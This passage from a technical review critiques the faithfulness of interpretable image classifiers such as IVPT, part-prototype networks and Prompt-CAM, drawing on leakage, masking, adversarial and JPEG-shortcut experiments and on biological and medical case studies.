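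IVPT's classification head doesn't use the class token directly, but the patches can take information from it at every layer. A class token that is trained for the task and identical for every input image is in effect an ordinary one-vector visual prompt, the kind IVPT was supposed to replace. The position embeddings may matter more. If each of the 1,369 positions has its own 768-number vector, the embeddings contain about 1.05 million trained numbers, roughly ten times the 106,850 that Wang and colleagues count for the prototypes and bias maps together.

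The published scores don't show how much of the adaptation to birds happens in these vectors. An easy test would be to train only the class token, the position embeddings, the register tokens and the final classification step, without merged prompts, and compare the accuracy with 90.8%. If the accuracy were close to that, the prompts would explain little of what the system had learned.

### Patches that carry the whole bird

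The link between a patch vector and the pixels underneath it may be the weakest, even though it seems the most obvious. Every layer of an image transformer lets each patch take in information from all the others. IVPT starts averaging only at the last four layers, and by then the vector at the wing's position may already contain information about the beak's colour from the many earlier layers.

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how well the vectors for one body part predict the attributes of another, compared with that part's own vectors. They averaged the vectors for each part and trained a simple classifier to predict attributes such as "has a black bill" from the average. With the recent image model DINOv3, wing vectors predicted head attributes almost as well as head vectors did, and the reverse also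 held.

Some of that could reflect real correlations between parts, because birds with black heads may often have black wings. To separate such correlations from leakage, Aniraj and colleagues repeated the test with each part processed in isolation, so that a wing vector could contain only information from the wing. The correct part then had a clearer advantage. They found leakage within objects in several widely used models, including the DinoV2 family, with which IVPT gets its best results. They call this leakage metonymy, after the figure of speech in which something is referred to by the name of a thing associated with it, such as "the crown" for a monarch.

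Four of IVPT's five authors also wrote *PDiscoFormer*, and IVPT borrows its distance formula and part-shaping losses from that earlier method. The shared authorship adds some weight to their argument that maps placed over late patch vectors can highlight the correct part and still be unfaithful.

Tomczyk and colleagues tested five trained classifiers, including PDiscoFormer, by processing each explained region alone. On the CUB photographs, PDiscoFormer's accuracy fell by 33 points. Part of this drop is to be expected, since the model had not been trained on isolated parts, such as a wing without the rest of the bird. But when the researchers retrained the last layers and the classification head under these conditions, the five classifiers regained only part of their lost accuracy.

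In another test, they painted over a body part with the average colour and checked how much evidence the classifier still attributed to it. In their examples, existing models kept between 75% and 95% of the original amount, so an explanation would still have shown a strong contribution from a part that was no longer in the picture.

IVPT is not one of the five classifiers, so these figures don't automatically apply to it. But like PDiscoFormer, it averages late patch vectors, and it takes them from a pretrained model whose layers stay frozen. I expect a similar result for IVPT, and the burden is on its supporters to show otherwise.

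A classifier that combines a wing with its surroundings may be working sensibly. A patch of plain brown feathers means little by itself, and people also use the rest of the bird to make sense of it. But if the score of 0.43 also depends on what the wing's patches absorbed from the beak, then the label "wing, 0.43" is wrong, and a developer who wants to know whether the model can identify birds with hidden beaks will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

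Preventing the mixing requires a different design. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) contrasts late masking, which selects regions after the model has computed its features, with early masking, which selects them before. In its system, one transformer processes the whole image and selects the regions, and a second transformer receives only those regions. The second transformer can't use the patches outside the mask, because attention between hidden and visible patches is zero. The mask's outline can probably still carry a little information about the hidden patches, since the first transformer draws it using the whole image.

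Tomczyk and colleagues go further: they process each part separately and add terms for pairs of parts. They report that their classifier beats the average accuracy of the leaky ones on a range of datasets, although their main model is much larger than DinoV2-B. If this advantage holds at equal size, designers of interpretable prompts would have little reason to keep masking late.

### The leg and the branch

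Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the regions are sometimes visibly wrong. In crowded pictures where a bird overlaps with branches, they often found that a prototype for "bird legs" responded to a branch whose bark resembled the scales of a leg. The classifier then gave high importance to the background.

The name may simply be too narrow. The prototype may stand for thin, rough, brownish cylinders, which include both legs and twigs.

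The consistency score would probably not reveal the mistake. A perching bird grips its branch, so a box centred on the bark just below the foot will often also contain the mark for the leg. The test only checks which of 15 body parts lie inside the box, and the branch is not one of them. A prototype that responded only to branches could pass as a consistent leg detector, at least for species usually photographed perching.

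Wang and colleagues reply that a developer who can see such a failure can improve the training data or delete the prototype. This argument has some merit, because a map that shows a suspicious region gives the developer something specific to investigate, unlike 50 unreadable vectors. The map is useful even if it is only roughly right, since the developer can follow up with a proper test.

But the reply covers only errors that people can see. If a classifier relies on the branch and the map highlights the branch, the developer will notice. But if the leg's patches have absorbed information about the branch, the map can highlight the leg while the classifier still relies on the branch, and the developer will see nothing wrong. A developer who has learned to spot errors on these maps may then put too much trust in maps that show none, like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

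Deleting the prototype may not remove the problem either. If the patches of the breast and the tail also carry traces of the branch, their concept scores can still depend on it. Wang and colleagues propose deletion but do not report a case in which it changed the classifier's behaviour as intended. If deleting a prototype had changed the errors as predicted, that would have been evidence that the classifier had used it.

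Wang and colleagues also trained IVPT separately on two collections of photographs, Caltech and PASCAL, and found that the regions that mattered most for "dog" and "person" differed between the two. They present this as a strength because the method adapts its concepts to the data. It does, and that is useful for checking a system in the setting where it will work. But the result also bears on whether people can learn about the world from the concepts. Dogs are the same animals in both collections, so at least some of the difference comes from how people photographed them. Someone who had only one of the two models could mistake a habit of photographers for a fact about dogs. Wang and colleagues list the prototypes' dependence on their source domain among the limitations.

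Their experiment on prostate tissue has the same dependence, with much higher stakes.

### Removing the wing

The missing experiment is to hide a region of the image from a trained IVPT classifier and check whether its prediction changes as much as the importance scores imply. Tomczyk and colleagues have already run a version of this experiment on other classifiers, so most of the design exists.

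Let $\hat c$ be the class that the model chose and $\mathcal N$ the three runner-up classes. The claimed contribution of region $k$ to the choice is

$$r_k = \frac{1}{4}\Big(h_{\hat c}(p_k^N) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c\in\mathcal N} h_c(p_k^N)\Big)$$

The four values add up to the model's margin $m(x)$, its lead for the chosen class over the average of the runners-up. The experimenter then paints over region $k$ in the original picture, before the first layer, and measures the actual effect:

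$$d_k = m(x) - m(x_{-k})$$

Here $x_{-k}$ is the picture without the region, and both margins use the same four classes.

Suppose the margin is 3, and IVPT attributes 2 of it to the wing and 0.5 to the head. If hiding the wing lowers the margin by 1.8 and hiding the head lowers it by 0.6, the explanation passes the test for this picture. If hiding the wing lowers it by 0.2 and hiding the head by 2.6, the map gave the wing the most weight, but the classifier was using the head. Over thousands of pictures, the experimenter can calculate the rank correlation between the claimed contributions and the actual effects, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.94 for Tomczyk and colleagues' own classifier and at most 0.34 for the existing methods.

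A grey hole in a bird is unusual, so the classifier may react to the hole itself rather than to the missing wing. To check for this, the experimenter should also try filling the hole with a blurred copy and with random noise, and should hide equally large areas that IVPT rates as unimportant. The hole may also change how IVPT divides the image into regions, so the experimenter has to keep the original map when recalculating the wing's score to see whether it disappears along with the wing.

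A classifier may use a region even if hiding it has little effect. If the head and the wing each suffice to identify a species, hiding either one changes little. Hiding both and comparing the result with the two separate effects would reveal this redundancy. *PDiscoFormer* encourages such redundancy by dropping whole part vectors during training to make the classifier learn from all the parts.

Painting over the wing tests whether the classifier uses the wing at all, either through the wing prompt or through the image patches, which contain the same information. To test whether it uses the *prompt*, an experimenter can leave the picture unchanged and replace that one merged prompt with its average over many other pictures. If the answers stay the same, the prompt's content made no difference, and even an accurate explanation of the prompt doesn't explain the decision.

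To test whether the "bird legs" prototype responds to the legs or the branch, an image editor can erase each in turn and leave the other. Photographs of the same species standing on sand would also help, because they contain real legs but no branch. A leg detector should respond to them as strongly as to the original images.

The amount of computation is manageable. Hiding each of four regions with three different fillings in all 5,794 test pictures takes about 70,000 runs of the model. The model processes more than twice as many pictures, roughly 150,000, during its 25 rounds of training, which took Wang and colleagues two hours on four graphics cards.

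## Tests of explanations that point to image parts

Nobody seems to have published the wing-hiding test for IVPT, but researchers have been testing the older, related part-prototype networks since at least 2021. These networks also highlight parts of an image as the reasons for a decision, and their designers present them as interpretable by construction.

ProtoPNet, the original one, starts by turning a picture into a coarse grid of vectors, called features, with one feature for each patch. It then compares every feature $z$ with every prototype $p$:

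$$s(z,p) = \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert + 1}{\lVert z-p\rVert + \epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, the score is 0.29 at a distance of 3, 0.69 at a distance of 1, and 2.4 at a distance of 0.1. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest score anywhere in the picture. The final layer then takes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. The weights start at 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.

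Late in training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the closest feature from a training picture of the same species, so every prototype is linked to a photograph. To explain a decision, the network draws a box around the best match in the new picture and shows it beside the training patch, which the user reads as "this part looks like that part".

### The head on the stomach

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) points out that such an explanation works only if the network's measure of similarity between image patches matches the user's, and tests this on the CUB bird photographs.

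In one experiment, researchers took pictures that ProtoPNet classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to see, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. They optimised the noise to move a prototype's best match to a different place in the picture. In a typical example, the network had matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. With the noise added, it matched the bird's stomach to the same prototype, with an even higher score, and still named the right species.

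They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 pictures and counted a picture as a success if they could move at least one. They tested networks built on two standard convolutional networks, and the success rate was 99.5% with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. The rate for a single prototype may be lower.

A defender of ProtoPNet could reasonably reply that its explanations are no more fragile than its answers, since accuracy fell to 0% for both networks when Hoffmann and colleagues aimed noise of the same strength at the species label instead. The defender could add that the box shows the calculation correctly, because the stomach's feature is close to the prototype after the change, and that the user is wrong to infer that the stomach must look like a head.

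The other experiment is harder to dismiss because it used no optimised noise. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training pictures as heavily compressed JPEG files. Similar differences in compression could arise when anyone collects pictures from several sources. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures with the same pattern of compression and on the original pictures.

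| Network underneath ProtoPNet | Accuracy with compression as in training | Accuracy on the original pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Half of the species had identical pictures in both tests, so the whole drop came from the other half. Assuming a network did equally well on both halves at first, its accuracy on the species whose pictures lost their compression fell from about 80% to between 9% and 18%. The networks evidently relied on traces of compression to recognize those species, yet the explanations showed ordinary matches between parts of birds. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression, the matching scores dropped sharply, although the patches looked much the same to a person.

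An explanation should reveal this kind of shortcut, but a user looking at the boxes would have had no reason to suspect it. A box can only mark where a match is, but compression affects the whole picture.

Both problems have partial remedies. Training on pictures with adversarial noise reduced the success rate of the first experiment to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal pictures by about 20 points. In the second experiment, compressing a random half of all the training pictures closed most of the accuracy gap, leaving accuracy at about 75% on compressed pictures and 77% on originals. However, a developer can apply that remedy only after learning about the compression, which the explanation should have revealed.

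### Changing only what lies outside the box

Hoffmann and colleagues changed the patches that the explanation was about, whereas Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, changed only the pixels outside the explained region. In each CUB test picture, they found the prototype with the strongest match, drew its box, and searched for changes outside the box that would weaken the match. If the match depended only on what the box contains, these changes would have no effect.

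They tested four part-prototype networks, all built on ResNet-34. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Shift of the box | Fall in match strength | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in match strength after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 | 1.7 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 | 0.1 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 | 8.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 | 1.7 |

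The shift is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. It probably overstates the problem, because the box surrounds the top tenth of the match scores in the picture, and its edges can move when scores elsewhere change even if the best match doesn't. After the repair, TesNet's box still shifted by 9%, although the match weakened by only 0.1%. The fall in match strength is the cleaner measure, and it varies a lot between designs. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet does well because it compares features with prototypes by projection rather than distance.

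Their repair changes training in two ways. The network processes a picture twice, the second time with everything outside the matched region blacked out, and is penalized if the two maps of match scores differ. The researchers also cover random rectangles in the training pictures with grey or noise. The repair removed most of the effect for ProtoPNet without lowering accuracy on normal pictures, but ProtoPool barely improved.

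The figure after the repair is the largest effect that one search found in 40 steps. A better search might find a larger effect, so a low figure doesn't prove that the box contains everything that matters.

### Birds explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) changed the prototypes but not the pictures. They trained ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on an image transformer, on the CUB bird dataset. They then replaced each prototype with the closest feature from a collection of car photographs and retrained the final layer to suit the new prototypes.

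| Transformer underneath ProtoViT | Bird prototypes | Prototypes from unfamiliar birds | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With car prototypes, two of the three networks lost at most 2.5 points. The altered DeiT-Small network recognised the least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye resembled a headlight (similarity 3.23 out of a possible 4). Another of the network's prototypes matched black wings to black car doors.

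These explanations are absurd but not necessarily false, because the altered network does compare the eye with the feature of a headlight. The experiment shows that the final layer can identify species from an image's similarity to almost any large set of reference points, and ProtoViT has 2,000 prototypes here. Random concepts worked nearly as well as named ones in concept bottleneck models for much the same reason. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes are parts that matter for telling birds apart.

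The column for unfamiliar birds may be more worrying than the one for cars, because a user would notice a headlight immediately but would probably accept a photograph of another bird's wing. Baniecki and Biecek took the unfamiliar bird prototypes from 13 species outside the 200 the network has to recognise.

They also attacked PIP-Net, a part-prototype network without replaceable prototype pictures, on photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones. They put a small patch in one corner of some training pictures, swapped the labels of those pictures, and added a penalty for any change in the explanation. On skin lesions, the accuracy of the most vulnerable version barely changed (from 87.6% to 87.5%), but the patch changed its answer in 91.0% of cases. In their examples of successful attacks, the explanation still points to the lesion or the bone and does not mark the patch.

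Checking the prototypes in advance wouldn't reveal the attack, since the pictures used to display them don't contain the patch. But the attack requires control over training, and it sometimes failed, with the network highlighting the patch after all. Like the disguised soft prompts of Khashabi and colleagues, it shows that misleading explanations are possible but is little evidence of how often they arise without anyone causing them. The JPEG experiment is better evidence of that.

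### How distant pixels get into a patch

All these networks compare features, and a patch's features can contain information from other patches. According to Aniraj and colleagues, part-prototype networks share this weakness with concept bottleneck models and classifiers that use attention maps.

One attention layer is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a picture has three patches (a wing, a beak and some sky), each described by two numbers. The first number represents dark feathers and the second represents beak colour, with red positive and black negative. The wing is (2, 0), the beak is (0, 3) and the sky is (0, 0).

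The layer gives each patch a weighted average of all the patches and adds it to the patch's own vector. (Real layers also transform the vectors, which doesn't matter here.) Suppose the wing gives a weight of 0.5 to itself, 0.4 to the beak and 0.1 to the sky. Its new vector is

$$(2,0) + 0.5\,(2,0) + 0.4\,(0,3) + 0.1\,(0,0) = (3,\ 1.2)$$

A "wing" prototype at (3, 1.1) is 0.1 away from the wing's vector, which gives a ProtoPNet score of 2.4. Painting the beak black changes the beak's vector to (0, −3) and, if the weights stay the same, the wing's vector to (3, −1.2). The wing's distance to the prototype grows to 2.3 and the score falls to 0.36, although the wing's pixels are unchanged. A user who saw only the box around the wing would look for the difference in the wing instead of the beak.

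A real image transformer repeats this mixing in a dozen or more layers. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring positions, so information from distant pixels takes more layers to reach a given position. When Sacha and colleagues built ProtoPNet on ResNet-34, match strength fell by 23.7%. It fell by 7.0% on VGG16, whose features draw on a smaller area of the image. We would expect this difference if mixing is the cause, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

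### Hiding everything else before classifying

Covering the beak after this layer comes too late. If we keep the wing's vector and set the other two to zero, we still have (3, 1.2), and the 1.2 came from the beak. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* applies the mask inside every attention layer instead. The weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ becomes

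$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(a_{il} + M_{il})}$$

where $a_{ij}$ measures how well the two patches match. $M_{ij}$ is 0 if both are visible and −∞ if either is hidden. Since $\exp(-\infty)$ is zero, a visible patch takes nothing from a hidden one. With only the wing visible, it gives itself a weight of 1 and its new vector is (4, 0), whatever the colour of the beak.

In the full system, PDiscoFormer selects the patches that the second transformer classifies. The researchers trained both models on CUB, then tested them on Waterbird200, which shows the same species against backgrounds where they don't belong.

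| Model | Accuracy on CUB | Accuracy with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DinoV2, fully fine-tuned | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| PDiscoFormer, four parts (late masking) | 89.1% | 76.0% |
| Two-stage model, four parts (early masking) | 90.1% | 86.1% |
| Late masking with supervised outlines | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Early masking with supervised outlines | 91.4% | 88.8% |

The last two rows give the clearest comparison. Both models got their masks from a system trained on labelled outlines, so mask quality can't explain the 14-point difference. A model can have an accurate outline of the bird and still rely heavily on the background if the mask comes late.

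On ordinary CUB pictures, the two-stage model was only 1.5 points less accurate than the fully fine-tuned one. The guarantee also requires more computation, because each picture passes through two transformers.

Early masking also made it possible to correct the model by deleting a part. In a test with cats and dogs, the training pictures mostly showed cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and one of the model's eight parts had come to mark indoor furnishings. Removing that part raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from 78.8% to 81.7%. Removing any other part made no difference or lowered accuracy, which is good evidence that the map had identified the problem correctly. Wang and colleagues propose the same kind of correction for IVPT but do not report a successful case.

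On chest X-rays, the researchers removed a part that covered the centre of the chest, where drainage tubes often lie. On a scale where guessing scores 50, the two-stage model's score for the hardest group rose from 65.9 to 67.3, but its overall score fell from 92.1 to 90.6. Removing a part from PDiscoFormer, which masks late, left its score for the hardest group at 48.1. The deletion probably failed because the remaining parts still contained the same information. In the test with cats and dogs, however, PDiscoFormer gained 1.3 points from a deletion.

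The guarantee covers less than the part maps suggest, because the system merges all the bird's parts into one mask before classifying, so the wing and the beak both stay visible and continue to mix. In the example with three patches, hiding only the sky would raise the beak's contribution to the wing's vector from 1.2 to 1.33, because the weights must still add up to 1. The design can therefore support the claim that the system used the bird rather than the branch, but it can't support a claim about which part of the bird the system used.

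That claim needs a model that keeps the parts separate, like the one by Tomczyk and colleagues. Other designs split the class score exactly among pixels or patches, but Tomczyk and colleagues note that those units don't correspond to the same region from one picture to the next. They therefore can't be labeled as parts such as a wing.

### Which results apply to prompts built from prototypes

The mixing of features applies directly to IVPT because it averages late patch vectors. How much this affects its explanations has to be measured on IVPT itself, because the ProtoPNet percentages come from convolutional networks and a different scoring rule.

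The car experiment would need to be changed for IVPT. ProtoViT's final layer receives only similarities to prototypes, whereas IVPT uses its prototypes to sort patches into regions and classifies from the averages of those patches. If someone replaced IVPT's prototypes with features of car parts, its final vectors would still be averages of patches from the bird image. Accuracy might therefore hold up even better than it did for ProtoViT, which would suggest that the prototypes' content matters little to the decision. A useful control would be to replace the prototypes with random vectors and retrain only the classification head.

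Hoffmann and colleagues' optimised noise would be a tougher test than the random noise used for IVPT's published stability score. Random noise seldom changes an image in the direction that moves a region, so a model can be stable under it and still be easy to mislead. IVPT's spatial bias, which favours certain positions whatever the picture contains, might make the map somewhat harder to move, but it wouldn't make the map more faithful.

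It is also unclear whether the hidden corner patch would work on IVPT. Baniecki and Biecek retrained all of PIP-Net, but IVPT leaves the transformer's layers frozen, so an attacker would have fewer parameters to adjust.

The 2026 experiments by Aniraj and colleagues and by Tomczyk and colleagues come closest to testing IVPT, since they cover the DinoV2 family and PDiscoFormer. Nobody seems to have repeated any of the older experiments on IVPT. The JPEG experiment would be the easiest first step because it needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers would compress the pictures of 100 species, train IVPT as usual, and compare its accuracy and importance scores on compressed and original test pictures. If accuracy collapsed while the maps still showed wings and heads, the maps would not have shown the main reason for the model's answers.

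Early masking would be harder to add to IVPT than to an ordinary classifier. Even if a designer computed the wing prompt from the wing's pixels alone, the prompt would then enter a transformer that also receives every patch of the picture, and the next attention layer would mix the prompt with those patches again. To guarantee that a "wing" score depends only on the wing, the designer would also have to hide the rest of the picture from the later layers and run those layers separately for each part.

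## Finding biological and medical traits with learned prompts

A developer could hide everything except the wing to test whether the wing is enough for a classifier. A biologist might instead want to know whether the classifier uses a difference between two species that people have missed. In *PROMPT-CAM*, Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues (2025) designed a visual prompt for this purpose, meant for categories that look much alike, such as related birds or moths. Their method names the species in a picture and marks its traits, the features that separate it from similar species.

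### One prompt for each species

In ordinary visual prompt tuning, the model classifies from the class token, and the prompts only influence it. Prompt-CAM learns one prompt per species and classifies from the prompts themselves. In the main version, the species prompts join the patches at the last layer of a frozen image transformer. The earlier layers receive other learned vectors, which belong to no species and adapt the model to the task as a whole. Each species prompt collects information from the patches through attention, and its output $z_c$ gives the score for species $c$:

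$$s_c = w^{\top} z_c$$

Training also adjusts the vector $w$, which all species share. The species with the highest score is the answer.

The explanation is a set of maps showing where the winning prompt attended. In the models shown, the last layer has 12 attention heads, and each spreads a total weight of 1 over the image patches, so one species can have up to 12 maps. To find the heads that matter, the researchers "blur" each head in turn by giving all patches equal weight, then recalculate the score. They keep the blur that leaves the score highest, and repeat this until blurring any other head would change the model's answer. For most species in the CUB bird photographs, about four heads are critical. The top two for the cardinal focus on the black markings of the face and the red of the breast.

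Chowdhury and colleagues share $w$ between species to stop the model from classifying by a general impression of the picture. In a simplified layer, the score is

$$s_c = \sum_j \alpha_{cj}\,(w^{\top} v_j)$$

where $\alpha_{cj}$ is the weight that prompt $c$ gives to patch $j$, and $v_j$ is the information it takes from there. If every patch carried the same summary of the whole picture, $w^{\top} v_j$ might be 3 for each of them. The weights add up to 1, so every species would score exactly 3 and the model couldn't choose. To tell species apart, the prompts have to attend to different places.

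Chowdhury and colleagues draw this conclusion for Prompt-CAM in general, but the argument holds only for the simplified layer. A real layer also adds the prompt's own vector to what the prompt has collected and passes the sum through a small nonlinear network. The output can therefore combine the species' identity with a summary of the whole picture, regardless of where the prompt attends. The blurring results give some reassurance that attention to particular places matters. For the yellow-breasted chat, the probability of the right answer drops sharply once eight heads have been blurred.

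Even in the simplified formula, a patch's contribution is its weight multiplied by $w^{\top} v_j$, but the map shows only the weight. Suppose a prompt gives the beak a weight of 0.6 and the wing a weight of 0.2, and $w^{\top} v_j$ is 0.1 for the beak and 5 for the wing. The beak then contributes 0.06 and the wing contributes 1, but the beak is three times as bright on the map.

The mixing of patches is also a serious problem here, because the species prompts take their information from the patches just before the last layer. By then, the wing's patches may contain a good deal of information about the beak. Blurring can't reveal this, because a blurred attention head loses its focus on the wing's whole vector, including whatever it has picked up from other patches.

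Chowdhury and colleagues' definition of "trait" can include things that aren't part of the animal. They reason that the right prompt must attend to patches that don't occur in pictures of other classes, and they equate such patches with traits. If only one species in a collection of photographs nests on a particular kind of cliff, the cliff meets this definition.

### Does Prompt-CAM find what the classifier uses?

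Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on 13 image datasets, including birds, dogs, fish, moths, fungi, medicinal leaves, cars and food. They compared its accuracy with that of linear probing, which trains only a final classifier on the frozen model's output. The supplement to *PROMPT-CAM* gives somewhat higher figures than the January 2025 version and adds two other pretrained models.

| Method and pretrained model | Birds-525 | CUB birds | Dogs | Pets |
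|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing, DINO | 98.1% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Prompt-CAM, DINO (January version) | 97.4% | 71.9% | 77.0% | 87.6% |
| Prompt-CAM, DINO (supplement) | 98.2% | 73.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Prompt-CAM, DINOv2 | 98.2% | 74.1% | 81.3% | 92.7% |
| Prompt-CAM, BioCLIP | 98.6% | 84.0% | 73.1% | 87.2% |

BioCLIP learned from a large collection of biological images, which probably explains why it does best on wild birds and worst on dogs.

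The researchers regard some loss of accuracy as unavoidable. They argue that a model that can use any information in an image will find shortcuts, so a model for studying traits must be more restricted. They show pictures that linear probing classifies correctly and Prompt-CAM doesn't, in which the distinguishing trait, such as a grosbeak's red breast, is barely visible. Linear probing presumably recognises these birds by their shape or background. If most of Prompt-CAM's extra errors are like this, its lower accuracy counts in its favour, but the researchers show only a few examples and don't report how many of the errors are of this kind.

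By contrast, IVPT, which builds its prompts from image regions, lost no accuracy and reached 90.8% on CUB with a DINOv2 model. The set-ups differ, so the gap of almost 17 points doesn't measure how much interpretability reduces accuracy. But on Chowdhury and colleagues' argument, high accuracy raises the question of whether the model still has access to information about the whole image, which IVPT's late patch vectors could well provide.

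The main evidence of faithfulness is a pair of scores called deletion and insertion. For deletion, the experimenter removes pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and averages the model's confidence in its answer as the pixels are removed. A low score is good because it means confidence fell early. Insertion starts from an empty picture and adds the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. On CUB, Prompt-CAM scored 0.09 for deletion and 0.61 for insertion. Layer-CAM, the best of three standard heatmap methods, scored 0.13 and 0.54.

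These scores come from changing the picture and running the model again, which makes them better evidence than human ratings. But the comparison isn't fair, because the researchers applied the rival methods to the linear probing classifier rather than Prompt-CAM's own. A classifier that depends on a few small details will lose confidence quickly when they disappear, so part of Prompt-CAM's lead may come from its classifier rather than its map. Running Layer-CAM on the Prompt-CAM classifier would separate the two effects.

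The researchers ran a more direct test on the red-winged blackbird. The maps highlight the red patch on its wing, the same feature given in the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's field guide. When the researchers edited the red out of a picture, the model called the bird a bronzed cowbird, a dark species without a red patch. But they used only one picture and don't report what happened when they edited a part that the map did not highlight.

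They also showed four correctly classified pictures, each of a different bird, to 35 people with no knowledge of the methods. For each picture, participants received a list of the bird's recorded attributes and ticked those they could see in the highlighted regions. They recognised 60.5% of the attributes with Prompt-CAM, compared with 39.1% and 30.4% for two part-prototype networks. Under this scoring, a map that highlighted the whole bird would do best. The list also contains only traits that people have already described, so a map would get no credit for highlighting a real difference that no ornithologist had noticed.

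*CARE* (2026) improves the method while still using prompts for each class to both predict and explain. It adds training terms that make the attention maps compact and different from one another. Like IVPT's training terms, these directly reward tidy maps.

Chowdhury and colleagues come closest to finding new biology in their experiment on fish. They trained separate sets of prompts for different levels of the taxonomic tree, hoping to discover or rediscover the features that taxonomists use to divide each group. For one anemonefish, the maps highlighted the tail and pelvic fin at the family level, and the pelvic fin and double stripe when the model had to separate two species. They call this result preliminary, and a taxonomist would recognise the features.

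### Glands and Gleason grades

The prostate experiment with IVPT is the closest medical equivalent. Wang and colleagues cut tissue images into 256-by-256-pixel squares and trained the model to give each a Gleason grade of 3, 4 or 5. They identify three of the resulting concepts as glandular vesicles, the lumen (the open space inside a gland) and general tissue. As the grade rises, the importance of the vesicle concept increases to about 0.6 and that of general tissue falls, while that of the lumen stays low.

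They explain the trends by saying that changes in the vesicles are a primary sign of prostate cancer, that the lumen has no direct relevance to cancer, and that general tissue probably loses importance because highly malignant tissue has changed so much. The usual definition of Gleason grades makes these explanations less plausible. Pathologists assign the grades by gland structure. Grade 3 tissue has separate, well-formed glands, at grade 4 the glands fuse or form poorly, and at grade 5 hardly any recognisable glands remain. It would be strange for a concept that stands for glandular vesicles to matter most where there are fewest glands.

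If the highlighted regions at grade 5 are sheets of cancer cells, the model may be using a valid sign that Wang and colleagues have mislabelled. The low score for the lumen is also less reassuring than they suggest, because an open lumen is part of what makes a gland well formed. If the lumen score had been high at grade 3, they could have called that consistent with pathology too, so the low score does little to support their interpretation.

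The trends are hard to interpret. The importance score at grade 3 presumably measures support for the answer "grade 3", and the score at grade 5 measures support for "grade 5", so a rise between them doesn't mean that one kind of evidence grows stronger as the cancer gets worse. If the scores are shares that add up to one, a rise in one concept's score also lowers the total for the others, so the three trends don't agree with the textbook independently.

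Wang and colleagues report no accuracy for this classifier, and their study with human participants used only bird pictures. An easy first step would be to ask a few pathologists to name the regions without telling them the grades.

### From a known fact to a discovery

Even if the names and scores are right, Wang and colleagues have only recovered a known fact. To propose a hypothesis, they would have to make a claim that pathologists haven't already made and could test, for example that the spacing of vesicles predicts how fast a grade 4 cancer will spread. It would become a discovery if someone measured the spacing in patients from other hospitals, without using the model, and found that it predicted the spread.

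Recovering known facts is a useful check on the method. If Prompt-CAM can't find the red patch on a blackbird, there is little reason to trust it on obscure moths. But success with known traits may not carry over to unknown ones, which are probably harder to see because people tend to notice conspicuous traits first. The people who name the regions also know what they hope to see, which could bias the names they choose.

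When an explanation contradicts the textbook, either one may be wrong, and the explanation method's accuracy on known facts doesn't show which. Suppose the method is used to test 1,000 possible traits that no expert has described, of which 20 are real. If it flags 80% of the real traits and 10% of the false ones, it will flag 16 real traits and 98 false ones, so only 14% of the flagged traits are real. Among those that also pass a second test with the same error rates, 57% are real, provided the two tests' mistakes are independent. Showing the same photographs to a second model wouldn't ensure independence, because both models could learn the same habit of the photographers.

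These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. The more surprising a claim is, the more evidence it needs from outside the model. iPrompt's semantic categories for brain tissue were essentially still a hypothesis, since nobody used them to predict the brain's response to new words.

### Interpreting the model or the world

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) raises the more basic objection that interpretability research is about the model and not about the world. Studying a model carefully can reveal a mechanism of nature only if the model has learned that mechanism, and a model can predict accurately without having learned it.

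The examples from biology are mixed. Sparse autoencoders applied to ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, recovered features that match binding sites and recurring structural patterns biologists already knew about. Results for models of single cells were worse. An analysis of two of them, Geneformer and scGPT, found that their attention patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. Such models also failed to beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

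In the clearest case, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. It learned to predict orbits accurately, even in systems not in its training data. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. This should have been easy for a model that had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws, but its predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its outputs across many solar systems, the result did not resemble Newton's law of gravity, and it changed with the slice of data they used.

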